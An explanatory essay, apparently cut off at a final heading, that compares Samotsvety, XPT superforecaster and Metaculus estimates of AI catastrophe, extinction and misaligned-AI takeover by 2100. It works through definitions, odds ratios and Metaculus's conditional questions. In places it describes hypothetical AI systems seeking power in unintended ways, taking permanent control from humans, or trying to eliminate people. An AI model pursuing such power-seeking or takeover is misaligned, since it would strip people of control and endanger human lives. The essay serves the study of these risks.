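# Comparing Samotsvety, Metaculus and tournament superforecaster estimates of AI catastrophe risk

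## The forecasts being compared

Several groups of forecasters have published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster for all of humanity this century. Three of the best-known sources are Samotsvety, a small team that competes in forecasting contests; the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022; and Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

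In autumn 2022, Samotsvety put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, while the median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions in tournaments run by Good Judgment, a forecasting project that grew out of psychologist Philip Tetlock's research.

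These numbers are easy to quote without the questions they answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of how much AI risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth, sets the probability of doom at 0.38% in one scenario, labelled "Superforecasters", and at about 0.01% in another, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The superforecasters were forecasting extinction under a strict definition, but "doom" usually covers much more than that.

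When the tournament team posted its AI results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader compared Samotsvety's 25% with another of the tournament's figures, a 2.13% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The reader asked how much weight Samotsvety's other AI predictions deserved. The team replied with reasons to favor each group. The tournament had more forecasters and rewarded them for good forecasts, and the participants who did best on its main long-run measure also gave the lowest risks. The team guessed that Samotsvety's members might have thought about the subject for longer and known the technology better. It found the two forecasts hard to compare directly. It still expected a large disagreement if both groups answered the same question, but thought it would be hard to work out how large.

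### The tournament

Before 2022, most published estimates of this kind came from single authors or quick polls. The economist Ezra Karger, who ran the tournament with Tetlock and others, described its origins in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The philosopher Toby Ord had just published his personal risk estimates in *The Precipice*, and the COVID-19 pandemic had begun, but Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group of people thought. Earlier work also used "risk from AI" for anything from public annoyance to extinction, so Karger's team spent about six months writing definitions, some of them pages long.

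The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October. Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, count 169 forecasters. Of these, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, the figures Williams gives in an account written with the Institute about other questions in the tournament. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reverses the two numbers. But the organisers' breakdown of the experts by field (32 in AI, 15 in long-run risk generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate) adds up to 80, and Hadshar's own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

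In the organisers' survey, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters said they had worked for more than 200 hours in the previous year on causes related to existential risk. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.

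Forecasting went in four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and participants debated and revised again.
4. Each team saw the forecasts and arguments of the other teams, and its members could update a last time.

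Participants also explained their forecasts in writing, and each team wrote up the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones. Everyone answered the core questions about extinction and mass death from AI, nuclear war and other causes. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much would be spent on the largest AI training run. According to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically put in dozens of hours.

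Rewarding forecasters for accuracy is harder when a question won't resolve until 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), published a few months before the tournament, explains that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. The tournament's organisers promised ordinary accuracy prizes for questions resolving in 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a personal probability and also predicted the answers of the other superforecasters and the experts, and those whose predictions came closest earned more. The rationale is that someone who can predict other careful people's answers has probably understood the considerations behind them.

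Some evidence connects skill at reciprocal scoring with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the connection holds over decades. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth on reciprocal scoring gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. This could mean that better forecasters see less risk, but the method may also partly reward familiarity with other superforecasters, a fairly small circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Hadshar points out that superforecasters beat experts on reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts.

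The superforecasters' final median forecasts for 2100 were 2.13% for an AI catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction caused by AI. The tournament's AI experts, about 30 of whom answered, gave medians of 12% and 3%. In the interview, Karger at one point gives 6% and 1% as the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of extinction caused by AI, but those are the tournament's figures for extinction from all causes.

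Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts despite months of argument. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since the right answer would not be known for decades. The 0.38% is therefore the settled view of people who had at least had the chance to hear the other side, though some participants later complained that discussion was thin and that effort declined over the months.

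The tournament can partly test how well a good short-run record carries over to questions about 2100, because some of its short-run questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them and found that superforecasters and domain experts had nearly identical accuracy overall. Superforecasters did worse on AI. Across four AI benchmarks, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, while the experts gave 24.6%. For one of the four, gold-level performance by an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about risk by 2100. This weakens the argument for trusting superforecasters' long-run numbers because of their short-run record, but it doesn't support the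 higher numbers either.

### Samotsvety

Samotsvety began when Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland forecast as a team on INFER, a forecasting site formerly called Foretell. They then invited others with strong records, mostly from the site Good Judgment Open and a few from INFER and Metaculus. Some members joined through social connections, which, Lifland writes, makes the group lean somewhat more towards effective altruism than it otherwise would. A few members are also superforecasters.

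The 25% comes from an informal survey that eleven Samotsvety forecasters answered. In a review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Lifland wrote that the group took AI risk more seriously than he had expected. A reader asked for the numbers, and the FTX Foundation separately asked for forecasts on three related questions, so he polled the group on all of them at once. The question behind the 25% was "What's your probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe?"

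APS-AI stands for advanced, planning, strategically aware AI. The term comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which argues step by step that such systems might seek power in ways their makers did not intend, and might eventually take it from humans altogether. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read at least that report, and those short of time had skimmed it or watched a presentation. The group had also discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. About five of the forecasters had some expertise in AI. Lifland, for example, had done a little research on making machine-learning systems robust to attack.

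Individual answers ran from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. He also published a lower figure of 14% for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined the group. In the same survey, the group gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as deeply.

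Samotsvety's forecasters had no time to write up their reasons, so their 25% is harder to examine than the tournament's medians, which come with team write-ups. Lifland is the only member whose reasoning is public, and his own estimate of AI takeover was higher than the group's, at 35%.

Lifland ranks his group's figures above a pooled forecast from superforecasters, and admits that he is biased. He points out that the group's three founders held three of the top four places on INFER's leaderboard, with no superforecaster ahead of them. He also cites two public questions on which he disagreed with superforecasters in advance and turned out closer. On one of them, whether Russia would invade Ukraine, superforecasters gave a 16% chance a few weeks before the invasion and he gave 45%. Another forum member objected that anyone can find cases where a good group was wrong, and that a fair test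 would fix the list of questions beforehand. The leaderboard is better evidence, but it covers questions that resolve within months or a few years, and the tournament's results give little reason to think that skill at those carries over to forecasts about 2100.

### Metaculus

Anyone can open an account on Metaculus and forecast. The site pools its users' forecasts on each question into one figure, which changes as people revise their answers, so unlike the other two it has no fixed closing date. Metaculus has never asked one simple question about AI catastrophe, but combining its users' answers to several questions gives a risk of a few per cent. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, by March 2026 Metaculus users put the risk of extinction or near extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points of that from AI.

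Samotsvety's write-up gives Metaculus little weight on AI. Lifland complains that the site's incentives encourage quick forecasts on many questions, and he guesses that fewer than one in five of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He would also rather pool a select group of high performers than everyone who chooses to answer. Both complaints seem fair, but pooling makes up for a lot of individual sloppiness. The tournament participants' median forecast on the resolved questions was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation.

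### Four kinds of bad outcome

The three groups were forecasting different events, and the vocabulary is easy to confuse.

The tournament defines an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period, which today would be more than about 800 million people. Metaculus uses a similar threshold, a fall of more than 10% in the population.

In the tournament, AI extinction means that AI causes human extinction or reduces the population below 5,000. Metaculus has a looser category, near extinction, for a catastrophe that goes on to reduce the population by at least 95%, which could leave as many as 400 million people alive.

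An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the plainest example, but the term also covers futures in which billions of people survive under conditions from which humanity can never recover. Ord uses a definition of this kind, which Hadshar therefore calls strictly broader than the tournament's.

A misaligned AI takeover happens if AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend take permanent control from humans. Most people would count that as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The tournament's questions instead depend on how many people die. If AI systems quietly took over every government and army but left the population alone, Samotsvety's question would resolve yes and both of the tournament's would resolve no. If a military's AI set off a nuclear war that killed a billion people but the surviving humans stayed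 in charge, the tournament could count that as an AI catastrophe, but it would not be a takeover. Since a takeover and a catastrophe as the tournament defines it can each happen without the other, a forecaster could consistently give either one the higher probability.

### Odds and the gap

To say how far apart two forecasts are, it helps to turn probabilities into odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability:

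$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap between two forecasts is one group's odds divided by the other's. Samotsvety's 25% for takeover is odds of 1 to 3 (0.25/0.75), and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is odds of about 1 to 262 (0.0038/0.9962), so the gap is about 87. The superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe is odds of about 1 to 46, so the gap between that and Samotsvety's 25% is about 15.

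Dividing the probabilities directly would give about 66 and 12, which are close to the odds ratios. The two measures differ much more when probabilities are high. A forecast of 99% is only about twice a forecast of 50%, but its odds are 99 times as high, reflecting the large disagreement about the chance that the event fails to happen (1% against 50%). The gap in odds is also the same whether the question is about disaster or its absence.

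Odds also make it simple to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence. A person's new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. A gap of 87 is therefore the strength of evidence that would move someone from 0.38% to 25%. That would take between six and seven independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if the event is coming as if it is not. A gap of 15 would take about four.

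The AI experts in the tournament gave catastrophe a 12% chance, which, measured by odds ratio, is closer to Samotsvety's 25% (a ratio of about 2.4) than to the superforecasters' 2.13% (about 6.3).

### What has to match

A gap of 87 or 15 reflects both real disagreement about the future and differences between the questions. Separating the two requires matching the forecasts on the outcome, the cause it names, the time horizon and forecast date, the condition the forecast assumes, and the method of averaging.

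| | Samotsvety | Tournament superforecasters | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Humans lose control to AI for good; no death toll needed | More than 10% of humans die within five years (2.13%); extinction or fewer than 5,000 people left (0.38%) | Population falls by more than 10%; separately, by at least 95% |
| Cause | Misaligned AI only | AI | An AI failure |
| Horizon and date | By 2100; autumn 2022 | By 2100; June to October 2022 | By 2100; users update continuously |
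| Condition | No catastrophe before APS-AI exists | None | Some questions assume that a catastrophe has happened |
| Method of averaging | Geometric mean of odds, 11 people less the highest and lowest | Median of 88 people | One figure pooled from all users who answer |

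## Deriving an AI catastrophe figure from Metaculus

Metaculus has no question that matches the tournament's definition of AI catastrophe, so a reader has to multiply the answers to two questions to get a comparable figure. The answer to a third question extends the result to near extinction. All three belong to the Ragnarök series, which a Metaculus user called Tamay began posting in October 2018.

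### The three questions

The chain starts with the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. In the population question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, Tamay (2018) asked for the chance of a fall of at least 10% within any period of five years or less.

For the cause question, forecasters estimate the chance that an AI failure is responsible if such a catastrophe happens. The rules, quoted in the forecasting essay *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, require a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)".

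For the 95% question, forecasters assume that AI has caused a catastrophe and estimate the chance that it will cut the population by 95% or more. Tamay's essay on the series, *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, allows 25 years for the population to fall that far.

The cause question and the 95% question both call for conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities given on the assumption that something else happens first. Someone who sees "27%" beside the cause question might take it for the chance of an AI catastrophe. It is really AI's share of whatever risk of catastrophe there is, so it has to be multiplied by the answer to the population question:

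$$P(\text{AI catastrophe}) = P(\text{catastrophe}) \times P(\text{AI is the cause} \mid \text{catastrophe})$$

$$P(\text{AI near extinction}) = P(\text{AI catastrophe}) \times P(\text{95\% fall} \mid \text{AI catastrophe})$$

The vertical bar means "assuming that".

### Multiplying the answers

In October 2025 Metaculus users gave 33% on the population question, 27% on the cause question and 30% on the 95% question. The arithmetic is then:

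$$0.33 \times 0.27 \approx 0.089 \qquad\qquad 0.089 \times 0.30 \approx 0.027$$

Metaculus forecasts imply a 33% chance of a catastrophe before 2100. AI would cause about 27% of these catastrophes, so the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 9%. Just under a third of AI catastrophes would lead to near extinction, which makes the chance of near extinction from AI a little under 3%.

The October answers come from different days, and the population question rose from 33% to 35% later that month. Around the start of November, the three answers were 35%, 28% and 30%, which gives 9.8% for an AI catastrophe and 2.9% for near extinction. In June 2026, Metaculus showed 25% for the cause question and 30% again for the 95% question. If the population question was still at 35%, the results would be 8.8% and 2.6%.

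The superforecasters in the tournament gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe, or odds of about 1 to 46. The 8.9% from October 2025 is odds of about 1 to 10.2, which is about 4.5 times as high, although the two forecasts are three years apart.

### Different people answer each question

Multiplying these answers is strictly valid only if the same person or group gave all of them. In October 2025 the population question had 413 forecasters, the cause question 433 and the 95% question 304. So at least 129 of the cause question's forecasters had skipped the 95% question, and at least 20 had skipped the population question.

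Even when the same people answer both questions, pooling the answers to each one before multiplying can give a misleading result. Suppose half of a group thinks a catastrophe is 60% likely and, if it happens, 80% likely to be caused by AI, while the other half puts both figures at 10%. The two halves' estimates of an AI catastrophe are then 48% and 1%, which average 24.5%. But averaging the answers to each question first gives 35% and 45%, and their product is less than 16%. The product is lower because the people who expect a catastrophe also expect AI to cause it, and pooling each question separately loses that connection. It is unknown whether Metaculus users follow this pattern, but it would be surprising if none did.

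The pooled answers also hide wide disagreement. When *Probability of AI-caused disaster* worked through the same chain, the population question was at 33% and the cause question at 40%, which gave a 13.2% chance of an AI catastrophe. The middle half of forecasts ran from 14% to 52% on the population question and from 15% to 75% on the cause question. Someone at the bottom of both ranges would put an AI catastrophe at 2.1%, and someone at the top of both would put it at 39%. If they were also at the bottom and top of the range for the 95% question, which ran from 15% to 87.5%, they would put near extinction from AI at 0.3% and 34%.

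The lower of these imaginary forecasters is very close to the median superforecaster in the tournament, who gave 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction. Views like the superforecasters' are therefore probably common on Metaculus, as are views well above Samotsvety's 25%.

### The 95% question is unstable

The weakest of the three answers is the forecast on Tamay's 95% question, which estimates how likely a catastrophe is to result in near extinction. It was 68% in October 2024, with 226 forecasters, then 45% around the end of that year, 22% in August 2025 and 30% in October 2025.

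These swings matter a great deal for the final figure. Taking the October 2025 value of 8.9% for an AI catastrophe and changing only the answer to the 95% question gives:

| Answer to the 95% question | Near extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 22% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 2.7% |
| 45% | 4.0% |
| 68% | 6.1% |

It's hard to think of anything that happened between October 2024 and August 2025 that would make an AI catastrophe three times less likely to be nearly total. A change in who was answering seems a better explanation, since the number of forecasters grew by about a third between October 2024 and October 2025. The question is also very hard, because a forecaster has to imagine AI killing at least 800 million people and then guess whether the deaths would stop there. That depends heavily on the kind of failure. An AI system trying to get rid of humans would probably not stop at 10% of the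 population, whereas a badly designed military system that started a war might.

The figure for an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on the 95% question and has been steadier. In October 2024 the population and cause questions were at 30% and 37%, for a product of 11%, close to the 9% a year later. The catastrophe figure is the one from the Ragnarök series to compare with the tournament's.

### The causes add up to more than 100%

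AI is one of seven possible causes in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, and each has its own question. If a catastrophe has one principal cause, the seven answers should add up to 100%. Answers from between the end of 2024 and early November 2025 add up to about 114%:

| Cause | Chance that it is the cause, given a catastrophe | Chance that it then cuts the population by 95% | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
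| AI failure | 28% | 30% | 8.4% |
| Biotechnology | 22.8% | 8% | 1.8% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 5% | 1.1% |
| "Other risks" | 20.6% | 23.9% | 4.9% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | no figure | |
| Nanotechnology | 2% | 48% | 1.0% |
| Total | 114.4% | | 17.3% |

Some of the excess might be legitimate, because the century could bring two catastrophes with different causes and some forecasters may have allowed for that. But the simpler explanation is that a different group answers each question, ranging from 30 forecasters for "other risks" to 434 for AI, and nobody has to make the answers consistent. People who worry about engineered pandemics, for example, are more likely to answer the question about them.

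Scaling the answers down to total 100% cuts AI's share from 28% to 24.5% and the chance of an AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 8.6%. The error from leaving them unscaled is small compared with the others.

Adding up the products in the table and multiplying by the 35% from the population question gives a 6.1% chance of near extinction from any cause, or 5.3% after scaling. That is close to the 5% that *The Economics of p(doom)* reports for Metaculus in March 2026.

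Adding the products assumes that at most one cause leads to near extinction. Tamay tested how much this assumption matters in his essay, about three years after the series opened. The sum was 3.67%, while treating the causes as independent, so that two could occur in the same century, gave 3.64%.

Tamay's totals were lower than today's partly because he used the "Metaculus prediction", which Metaculus has at times calculated alongside the community prediction. It gave more weight to users with strong track records and moved further towards 0% or 100% when many of them agreed. Every calculation above uses the community prediction, which is the figure on the question pages. A published Metaculus figure may therefore be several times lower than the one a reader gets by multiplying the answers on the site, even when both refer to the same questions.

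### The extinction questions

Metaculus also has questions about extinction that need no multiplication. The most popular is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). In October 2025, about 1,800 forecasters put the chance of extinction by then, from any cause, at 1%.

Another question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), comes much closer to the tournament's definition of AI extinction and uses the same threshold of 5,000 people. In October 2025, the forecast was 2%, from 76 forecasters. The rules are fairly loose about causes, counting AI as the cause if the disaster would have been extremely unlikely without its substantial involvement in the preceding year. In odds, 2% is 1 to 49 and the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction is about 1 to 262, so the Metaculus odds are a little over 5 times as high.

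The two Metaculus answers aren't strictly contradictory, although AI alone seems to be twice as dangerous as all causes combined. A population of 4,000 counts as a yes for lbiii and a no for jzima, as long as some of the 4,000 have living descendants in 2100. If both answers were exactly right, there would have to be survivors at the end of the century in at least half of the futures in which AI cuts humanity below 5,000.

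That is a large number of survivors. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites a meta-analysis with a median estimate of 4,169 for the smallest population that can sustain a species, and its author expected extinction to be very likely below 5,000, though people who could edit their DNA might avoid the effects of inbreeding. An AI system that had already killed more than 99.999% of humanity might also keep trying to kill the survivors. Rounding may explain some of the difference, since 1.4% would appear as 1% and 1.6% as 2%.

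The rest is probably due to differences in who answered. The question from lbiii belongs to a small set on AI risk, called "Conditional Trees", so the people who find it are likely to be interested in AI risk already. The general extinction question is one of the best known on the site and attracts all kinds of users. If the same 76 people had answered both questions, they would probably have given a higher figure for extinction from any cause.

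Forecasters on the general question also have an incentive to give low probabilities, because they can earn points if humanity survives but won't be around to lose any if it doesn't. Some users have joked about exploiting this, though hardly any of them can expect to be alive in 2100 to receive the points.

Other questions about extinction are just as hard to reconcile. In October 2025, 142 forecasters on *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) put the chance at 2%. On another question, Metaculus users' median date for the first general AI system was February 2033, as of June 2026. If AGI is nearly certain to arrive this century, and extinction follows within five years 2% of the time, then the chance of extinction by 2100 should be at least about 2%, not 1%.

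### The complaint about contradictions

Michael Dickens, who writes about existential risk, would like to trust these forecasts as he more or less trusts Metaculus forecasts of elections. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast* explains why he can't. When he wrote it, the general extinction question was at 0.3%. The Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%, using the community predictions, or 3.66% using the Metaculus predictions. A third question, on how the level of existential risk depends on when AGI arrives, had answers from 9.3% to 50%. Dickens thought these answers might be consistent with the Ragnarök figures but were definitely inconsistent with the 0.3%. He trusted his own estimates more than any of the pooled forecasts, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%.

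A reader replied that "these are different questions". By then the general extinction question had risen to 0.5%, and the reader got 3.5% from the Ragnarök series for a population fall of 95% or more. The reader pointed out that both figures could be right if about one in seven such falls ended in complete extinction (0.5 / 3.5 ≈ 14%), but did not personally hold this view.

Metaculus users have answered almost exactly that question. In November 2025, 44 of them gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, a fall of about 95%, by 2100. Multiplying this by the 5.3% to 6.1% chance of near extinction gives a 1.2% to 1.3% chance of extinction, compared with 1% on the general extinction question. The reader's reply therefore works well for the general extinction question and the Ragnarök series. A 22% chance of extinction after near extinction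 is also reasonable, since 400 million is more people than were alive for most of history.

But the reply doesn't make all the answers agree. If the 22% also applied to AI, a 2.9% chance of near extinction from AI would imply about a 0.6% chance of extinction from AI, far below the 2% from lbiii's question. Perhaps an AI catastrophe would be much more likely to kill everyone than a nuclear war or a pandemic. Tamay suspected something similar, and thought AI's share of complete extinctions might be even higher than its share of near extinctions. The 2% for AI would then fit the Ragnarök series, but the 1% for all causes combined would be too low.

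The question about AGI's arrival date gives a figure that is even further away. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that Metaculus users gave a 50% existential risk if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030, 29% if it arrives in the 2030s, 12% for 2040 to 2060 and 8% for 2060 to 2100. The median arrival date is February 2033, so at least half of the probability falls in periods with a risk of 29% or more, which makes the overall risk at least 14.5%. This is several times the Ragnarök series' figure for near extinction. It doesn't strictly contradict the extinction questions, because an existential catastrophe can leave billions of people alive, but accepting both figures would mean that most existential catastrophes from AI leave more than 5% of humanity alive.

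### How much weight to give the figures

When Eli Lifland published Samotsvety's forecasts, a reader asked why the group's 25% was about ten times a Metaculus estimate of 2% to 2.5%. Lifland repeated the write-up's two criticisms of Metaculus, its shallow forecasts and open membership. He added that the Metaculus prediction, which gives good forecasters more weight to make up for open membership, had barely done better than the community prediction. On yes-or-no questions, the Metaculus prediction's average score at resolution was 0.438 and the community prediction's was 0.426, where higher is better.

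Another forecaster supported him by pointing to Lifland's own record on Metaculus. Lifland was about as accurate as the whole community, even though he had forecast on a large number of questions, so a group of people like him should comfortably beat it. This argument is reasonable for questions that resolve soon. Lifland himself warned readers not to overestimate the precision of his group's numbers and to treat them as a few data points among many.

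Some evidence favours Metaculus. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave it a weight of 0.23 when combining several judgement-based forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, less than Samotsvety but more than some well-known individual forecasters. Metaculus also has a decent record on forecasts made a few years ahead. Its accuracy can be measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Community predictions scored 0.092 at resolution, 0.145 a year earlier and 0.133 three years earlier, although only 57 questions had run for three years. None of this tests forecasts for dates anywhere near 2100, and Dickens cites an analysis that found Metaculus forecasts were less accurate over longer periods.

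Lifland's criticism also doesn't show whether the Metaculus figures are too low or too high. Shallow thinking could make them too low if the case for AI risk takes time to understand, or too high if a dramatic scenario is easy to picture and its flaws are hard to find. Tamay also argued in his essay that the people who worry most about catastrophes may be the most likely to answer these questions and keep their answers up to date, which would push the figures up.

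Small numbers of forecasters add to the problem. Dickens quotes Linch, an active forecaster, who thought one of his comments had moved the community's estimates by about 10%. An estimate from 76 forecasters can change just because a few more people find the question. The 9% for an AI catastrophe, which rests on more than 400 people for each answer, therefore deserves more weight than the 2% for a population below 5,000, even though the 2% is easier to compare with the tournament.

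## Matching the outcome being forecast

In October 2025, Metaculus users estimated about a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 2% chance of AI cutting the population below 5,000. These two events differ mainly in how many people die, so they fit on one scale of severity. Takeover and existential catastrophe don't fit on that scale, because either could happen without mass death.

### A scale of deaths

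The mildest outcome on the scale, a disaster that kills more than a million people in a single year, comes from a forecast Samotsvety published in October 2024. The other forecasts in the table are for 2100, and the percentages of humanity assume a population of 8 billion.

| Outcome | Deaths needed | Most people who could be left | Forecasts for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million deaths in a year | 0.0125% of humanity | Almost everyone | Samotsvety 10%, within ten years |
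| AI catastrophe | 10%, within five years | 7.2 billion | Superforecasters 2.13%, tournament's AI experts 12%, Metaculus about 9% |
| Near extinction | 95%, within 25 years | 400 million | Metaculus about 2.7% |
| AI extinction | 99.99994% | 4,999 | Superforecasters 0.38%, tournament's AI experts 3%, Metaculus 2% |

An event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive has also killed more than 95% of humanity, more than 10%, and more than a million people in a year. For the same cause and the same period, then, nobody can consistently give a severe outcome a higher probability than a milder one:

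$$P(\text{under 5,000 left}) \le P(\text{95\% die}) \le P(\text{10\% die}) \le P(\text{a million die in a year})$$

Any extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe, because more than 10% of people would have to die within some five-year period. A population that lost a tenth of its people every five years from 2022 would still number about 1.5 billion at the end of the century. A decline spread over more than 25 years would not strictly meet Metaculus's definition of near extinction, but few forecasters can have had such a slow decline in mind.

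The inequalities put bounds on forecasts that a group never gave. The tournament had no question about a 95% fall, but if its superforecasters were consistent, their median for one would lie between 0.38% and 2.13%. Metaculus users' 2.7% is 1.3 to 7.3 times as high.

The steps of the scale are very uneven. A catastrophe requires 800 times as many deaths as a million-death year, while extinction requires ten times as many as a catastrophe. Going from near extinction to extinction adds 5% of humanity to the death toll but cuts the survivors from 400 million to under 5,000. Most of the tournament teams' arguments about extinction are about those last survivors.

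### Outcomes that need no deaths

Existential catastrophe includes extinction. It also includes a misaligned AI takeover, if permanently losing control counts as losing humanity's long-term potential. That gives two more inequalities:

$$P(\text{extinction}) \le P(\text{existential catastrophe}) \qquad P(\text{takeover}) \le P(\text{existential catastrophe})$$

Someone who gives 25% for takeover therefore has to give at least 25% for existential catastrophe. Someone who gives 0.38% for the tournament's version of extinction has to give at least about 0.38% for existential catastrophe. This bound is approximate because the tournament's version allows for a few thousand survivors, who might eventually rebuild.

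The probability of takeover could be higher or lower than the probability of catastrophe, since each can happen without the other. The same is true of takeover and extinction. For example, terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen that wipes out humanity without any AI system trying to gain control.

Hadshar's table of AI catastrophe forecasts sets the superforecasters' 2.13% beside a figure of about 14% from Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, though the two figures are for different outcomes. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of four steps in his argument (65% × 80% × 40% × 65%) to get the 14%, which is the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in unintended ways with a large impact. He illustrates that impact with more than a trillion dollars of damage. A trillion dollars is about 1% of the world economy's annual output, and AI systems could do that much damage without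 killing anyone. Carlsmith put existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, so he expected a little over a third of these events to end in permanent disaster.

### How often a catastrophe becomes extinction

The tournament asked the same people about AI catastrophe and AI extinction. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives the share of AI catastrophes that the group expects to end in extinction.

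| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Tournament's AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Metaculus users | 8.9% | 2.7% (near extinction) | 30% |

The 30% is the answer to Metaculus's 95% question, which covers a milder outcome than the other two shares. There are two ways to estimate Metaculus's share at the tournament's threshold. Dividing the 2% that Metaculus users gave for a population below 5,000 by the 8.9% for catastrophe gives 22%, in line with the tournament. Multiplying the 30% by the chance that extinction follows near extinction, which a small group of Metaculus users put at 22%, gives about 7%. Neither method is reliable, because different people answered each question.

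The superforecasters and the experts disagree much more about the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity than about the share of such catastrophes that would end in extinction. If the superforecasters kept their 2.13% for catastrophe and adopted the experts' share of 25%, their extinction forecast would rise only from 0.38% to 0.53%. If they kept their own share and adopted the experts' 12% for catastrophe, it would rise to 2.1%.

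A small 2023 follow-up study, which also asked about the deaths of 60% of humanity, suggests the same. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, concluded that the dispute was about more than whether a handful of people would survive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* does list the difficulty of killing everyone, but as one of four main sources of disagreement.

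The shares also need some caution, because dividing one median by another doesn't give the median forecaster's view. Suppose three people put catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction at 0.9%, 0.01% and 0.5%, respectively. The medians are 2% and 0.5%, which gives a share of 25%. But the three people's own shares are 90%, 0.5% and 5%, with a median of 5%.

The pattern does not hold for forecasters with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' answers. The 16 superforecasters with the best scores gave 1.82% for catastrophe, almost the same as other superforecasters, but only 0.088% for extinction, about 5% of their catastrophe estimate. The five experts with the best scores gave 3% and 0.24%, a share of 8%. Among superforecasters, at least, the best scorers were unusually doubtful that a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

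Extinction's share of catastrophe risk also depends on the date. For 2030, the superforecasters gave 0.01% for catastrophe and 0.0001% for extinction, a share of 1%. Their share rises to 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100, while the experts' share rises from 6% to 22% and then 25%. An early catastrophe would probably involve fairly limited AI systems, for example in a war that people started, and these would be much less able to kill everyone than later systems. The 18% share therefore applies only to forecasts for 2100.

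Superforecasters seem to regard AI as unusually likely to kill everyone if it kills many. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. Their extinction estimate for nuclear weapons is under 2% of their catastrophe estimate, about a tenth of the ratio for AI. They therefore rank nuclear weapons as the greater risk for catastrophe and AI as the greater risk for extinction.

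At the other extreme, an older set of forecasts from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which Hadshar lists, gives a 5% chance that superintelligent AI kills a billion people by 2100 and also a 5% chance that it causes extinction. That leaves no probability for a disaster that kills a billion people but not everyone.

### Why the tournament's teams doubted extinction

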